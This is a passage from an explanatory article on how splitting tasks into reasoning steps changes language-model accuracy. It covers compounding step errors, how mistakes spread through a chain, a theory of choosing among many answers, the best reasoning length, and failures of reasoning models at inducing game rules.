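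Turning off a model's reasoning may not produce a direct answer. Google's guide *Thinking* warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text in its reply when its reasoning budget is zero.

Evaluators can't use the forced baseline on Fable 5.2 either, because the system rejects any request that supplies the start of the model's reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept the previous version, Fable 5.1, from reasoning, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Evaluators can still compare low with high effort, which measures the value of more reasoning. The fairest control for a planning prompt on such a model is the plain question at the same effort setting, with hidden reasoning tokens counted for both.

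## Why splitting a task removes errors in some cases and adds them in others

Chain-of-thought can remove most of a model's math errors when the comparison is with direct answers given without any reasoning. But in several of the earlier comparisons, extra steps or calls produced more wrong answers. Splitting a task can do either because a smaller step is easier to get right than the whole task, but every step is another chance to fail, and later steps build on the results of earlier ones.

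### When every step has to be right

The formula for the last-letter lists applies to any task in which one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each of n independent steps right with probability p gets the answer right with probability pⁿ. The table gives this probability in percent.

| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0 | 95.1 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
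| 95% | 90.3 | 77.4 | 59.9 | 35.8 |
| 90% | 81.0 | 59.0 | 34.9 | 12.2 |

The formula also gives the accuracy each step needs for a split to help. If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly without splitting them, a split into four steps helps only if it gets each step right more than 88 percent of the time. With eight steps, it needs about 94 percent. The model can also fail to find a correct split. If it finds one only 90 percent of the time, each step in a four-step split needs an accuracy above 90.4 percent.

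*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts GSM8K problems by number of steps and reports how many Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, solved. These figures allow a check on real problems. The last column gives the accuracy per step that pⁿ implies.

| Steps | Problems | Solved (%) | Implied accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 786 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| 4 | 2,022 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
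| 6 | 484 | 90.9 | 98.4 |
| 7 | 137 | 85.4 | 97.8 |
| 8 | 58 | 67.2 | 95.2 |

At a constant 99.4 percent per step, the model would have solved about 95 percent of the eight-step problems. It solved 67 percent, so individual steps became less reliable as problems got longer, as they did on the last-letter task. The 67 percent figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The full count of 7,473 problems matches the size of GSM8K's training set, which the model may have seen, so its accuracy on new problems could be lower.

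Differences between problems have the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its problems and 90 percent of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95 percent, so the formula gives 59.9 percent accuracy on ten-step problems. The true figure is 67.4 percent because the mistakes cluster in the harder half.

The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. If a model with 95 percent accuracy per step corrects half of its errors, its success rate over ten steps rises from 59.9 to 77.6 percent.

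### How mistakes spread through a chain

Zhang's team measured how well the model recovers from mistakes by putting an error into one step of correct GSM8K solutions and having the model continue from there. In four-step solutions, a wrong number in step 2 lowered final accuracy by 15 points, compared with 30 points for one in step 3 and 52 for one in step 4. After an early mistake, the model still has several steps in which to recover.

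That pattern is less certain than the main results suggest. The same paper's appendix reports a loss of about 60 points whether the wrong number is in step 2, 3 or 4, and does not explain why this differs from the main results. In both sets of results, some replies still reached the right answer after the inserted mistake.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that early mistakes can be very hard to undo. They tested two small reasoning models on AIME competition problems, starting each model's reasoning with a correct worked solution from which they had removed the sentences that state the answer. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or by 10 wherever it still appeared. This change cut accuracy from 94.8 to 28.5 percent for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.4 to 37.0 percent for Qwen3 8B.

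Zhang's early errors are in an intermediate calculation, when much of the problem is still unsolved. Liao's models, however, start from what looks like a finished solution, so little prompts them to redo it. A wrong plan or a wrong result from an earlier call resembles the second case, because the next call is given it as settled. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose errors often appeared early and grew through later steps that each made sense given the one before.

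However, a model can often still avoid a wrong answer late in its reply. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off replies after three-quarters of their length and had the model write the rest again. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, repeated its original answer 95.5 percent of the time when it was right, but only 61.7 percent when it was wrong. On a set of olympiad science problems, the figures were 66.0 and 22.3 percent. Models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

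The model may replace one mistake with another, so a changed answer is not always correct. But whether an answer reappears is useful for choosing between answers. When Iwase and colleagues gave more weight to answers that reappeared, they typically matched the best accuracy of an ordinary vote with less than a quarter of the tokens.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) traces how wrong answers form on math problems. At every step of a reply, the researchers had the model write 50 new endings and counted how many reached the original reply's final answer. For small Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, the wrong answer was fixed from the start in only 1 to 3 percent of wrong replies. In about half of the wrong replies, a single step accounted for most of the shift toward the wrong answer. With thinking mode on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model drifted gradually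 in 59 percent of its wrong replies and shifted suddenly in 24 percent. Checking individual steps may therefore catch fewer errors in long reasoning, where errors often develop over several steps.

### Replacing one large choice with several small ones

The formula pⁿ does not show how much easier a smaller step is. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) offer a theory of this in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* They treat answering a question as choosing one of m possible answers and work out how the chance of a wrong choice grows with m.

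Their argument uses the number of training examples, D, and the *intrinsic dimension*, d, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. More possible answers make the choice harder for two reasons:

- Each answer has fewer training examples, D/m on average. A new question therefore lies farther from the nearest example with the same answer, by a distance that grows as (m/D)^(1/d).
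- The inputs that belong to different answers lie closer together. The model's output must therefore change more sharply from one input to the next, at a rate that grows at least as m^(1/d).

The chance of error is at most the distance multiplied by the rate. If the rate is no higher than it has to be, the error grows in proportion to

m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

With the training data and the dimension fixed, the error in choosing among m answers is proportional to m^(2/d). Suppose a chain of reasoning reaches one of N answers through several smaller choices, with m₁ options at the first step, m₂ at the next and so on, so that N = m₁ × m₂ × ⋯. The error of a direct answer is then proportional to the product m₁^(2/d) × m₂^(2/d) × ⋯. The chance that a chain goes wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the chain's error is at most proportional to the sum m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d)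 + ⋯.

| Dimension | Possible answers | Direct cost | Split | Cost of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 64 | Three four-way choices | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | Two eight-way choices | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | Three four-way choices | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | Two eight-way choices | 2.83 + 2.83 = 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Two two-way choices | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |

With dimension 2, splitting a choice among 64 answers cuts the error by a factor of more than five. With dimension 4 the reduction is much smaller, and with only four possible answers splitting increases the error, because a sum is smaller than a product only when the numbers are large enough.

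The error is lowest when every step offers the same number of options, e^(d/2), where d is the dimension. That is about 2.7 options for dimension 2 and 7.4 for dimension 4. The best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N, or about four steps for 64 answers in dimension 2. Reasoning for more steps than this adds error. If a model spreads the three four-way choices over twelve steps, each step offers only about 1.4 options, and the total error measure rises from 12 to 17.

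The theory assumes that each question has one correct answer, that the possible answers are about equally common in the training data, and that similar inputs usually have the same answer. It also assumes that the model already recognizes the sensible next steps and only has to choose among them. Nadgir and colleagues therefore apply it to math, logic and code, but not to creative writing. The theory also doesn't cover cases where the model misreads a word problem or cannot find a useful split.

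Another weakness is that the calculation compares two upper limits on error. A smaller upper limit for the chain does not guarantee a smaller error unless both methods come about equally close to their limits.

The evidence is strongest for small models on artificial tasks. Nadgir's team trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on logic puzzles with a known number of options at each step. Errors were lowest when every step had the same number of options. Extra steps increased errors when each step had few options and reduced them when each step had many, as the theory predicts.

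They also had an image model sort photographs into different numbers of groups. Its error grew roughly as m^0.31 when the groups were meaningful and hardly changed when they were random. That exponent implies a dimension of about 6.5. They call this close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, although it lies outside that range. The evidence for language models is less direct. Qwen3-32B was much less uncertain about each next word of a worked GSM8K solution than about an answer it had to give at once.

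### The best length for a chain of reasoning

If short chains leave steps that are too hard and long ones add chances to fail, accuracy should peak somewhere in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, tested this by training small models to add up lists of numbers and controlling how many additions each step covered. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was highest with five steps:

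| Steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 96 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 68 |

The smallest steps were also less accurate individually. The formula pⁿ implies 99.2 percent accuracy per step for the five-step chains and 98.4 percent for the 24-step chains. At each step, the model also has to pick out the next part of the sum and copy what remains, and smaller additions do not make that easier. Wu and colleagues include this in their formula, which multiplies the probability that the model poses the right subquestion at each step by the probability that it answers it correctly.

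They also had models of different sizes write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard MATH problems. The most accurate length was 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. A stronger model can do more in one step, so it gains less from small steps. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also found that the best length grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks as models become more capable.

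Written reasoning seems to help mainly with keeping track of a long sequence. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) tested 15 models on ten tasks that a simple machine could solve by moving from one state to the next. In one task, the model reads a string of ones and zeros and says whether the number of ones is odd or even. A longer string takes more steps, but there are always just two states, odd and even. Across models, the reply length that gave the highest accuracy correlated strongly with the number of steps (0.80 on average) and only weakly with the number of states (0.23).

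In most studies of full-size models, the researchers did not control how long each reply was, which weakens the evidence. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled many answers to each question. The shortest were right more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 points on the math benchmarks, and the longest were right less often. Because the answers compared were to the same question, these differences can't be explained by hard questions getting longer answers. But a model may write more because it is trying to recover from a mistake, so shortening every reply would not necessarily produce the same gain.

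Nadgir and colleagues came closer to a direct test by varying the prompt, from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. Qwen2.5 7B made the fewest errors with reasoning of medium length on GSM8K and MATH-500. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on most AIME problems, after the researchers grouped the problems in the way that made the pattern clearest. They write that these tests do not definitively prove that a best length exists.

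On very hard questions, the best reasoning length may cost more than most users would pay. Claude Fable 5.1 was still more accurate at maximum effort than at low effort on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Reasoning toward the wrong rule

The theory of small choices assumes that each step moves toward the answer. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied a task where steps often fail to do this. The task tested inductive reasoning, which is finding a general rule from examples. The models read short records of games based on chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack, and had to state the rules behind them.

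The chess test used 225 game records, each with four ordinary rules and four invented ones. An ordinary rule might be that a piece moves diagonally, and an invented one that a piece moves any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. GPT-4o judged three times whether each stated rule matched the real one, and the majority judgment was used.

Most models found more than 90 percent of the ordinary rules. The four reasoning models did worse than the four non-reasoning models on the invented rules. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 percent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25 percent.

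This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems, because the test compared different models rather than one model with and without reasoning. It used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also judged all the answers, including its own.

Jin and colleagues then sorted the failures of three reasoning models into three types. A *bad split* means the model asked the wrong subquestions, such as whether a chess square's coordinates add up to a prime number. *Faulty solving* means it asked sensible questions but answered them wrongly. *Stopping at the wrong point* means it reasoned too long or too briefly before answering. The table combines the failures of all three models.

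| Game | Failures | Bad split | Faulty solving | Wrong stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3,659 | 4.7% | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 12.1% | 82.0% | 5.8% |
| Dice | 151 | 6.0% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Blackjack | 191 | 7.9% | 87.4% | 4.7% |

Half of the failures came from one kind of faulty solving, using arithmetic where it did not belong. In one chess game, a model calculated the straight-line distance of a move as 7.28 squares and decided the piece could go anywhere within about 8. The label for the last type of failure is doubtful, because the model in the published example worked out the correct rule and then wrote "vertical" instead of "diagonal" in its final sentence, an error that has little to do with when it stopped.

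The researchers tried a separate fix for each type:

- **For bad splits,** a template had the model list the elements of the game, propose rules and check them against the record.
- **For faulty solving,** an example showed how to reason from patterns without arithmetic.
- **For stopping too late,** the prompt set a limit of 1,000 tokens.

The template helped most in chess and blackjack, and the worked example helped most in dice and Texas Hold'em. The token limit helped moderately in every game. Guided reasoning raised accuracy on three of the invented rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40 percent. Combining all three fixes usually worked best, though a single fix sometimes did better. In most games, the combination made the reasoning models outperform the ordinary ones.

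The template designed to prevent bad splits was the most useful fix for the chess failures, although bad splits caused under 5 percent of them. Its instruction to check each rule against the record probably also prevented solving errors.

Jin and colleagues also present a proof that error must fall and then rise as reasoning gets longer. Their own formula for steps of equal weight contradicts it, because the error in that formula moves steadily toward a fixed value without reversing. The case for a best reasoning length therefore rests on the experiments and the other theories.

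### What this explains in the earlier experiments

Most of the earlier experiments did not measure the accuracy of individual steps, so the explanations that follow are plausible but untested.

Least-to-most prompting did well on last-letter concatenation and SCAN because it made each step more accurate and the model almost never split the task incorrectly. On math word problems, it changed step accuracy very little. Plan-and-Solve reduced skipped-step errors but not misreadings of the problem. The stories built on unrelated facts avoided the pⁿ penalty because each fact was scored separately, so one wrong fact did not make the whole answer wrong.

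Chain-of-thought helps most on math because a problem can have many possible answers, and the written steps gradually narrow them down. It adds little to most multiple-choice questions about knowledge or common sense, which have few possible answers and few steps to write out separately. Chain of Draft loses accuracy on GSM8K, though not on the simple sports questions, because each of its steps contains more work.

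Methods that use several model calls did worse than chain-of-thought on GSM8K because they added steps where results pass from one call to the next, without making the arithmetic easier. On grade-school science questions, planning only added another step where the model could make a mistake. The pⁿ formula also fits the mistakes some models made on easy questions when they reasoned before answering.
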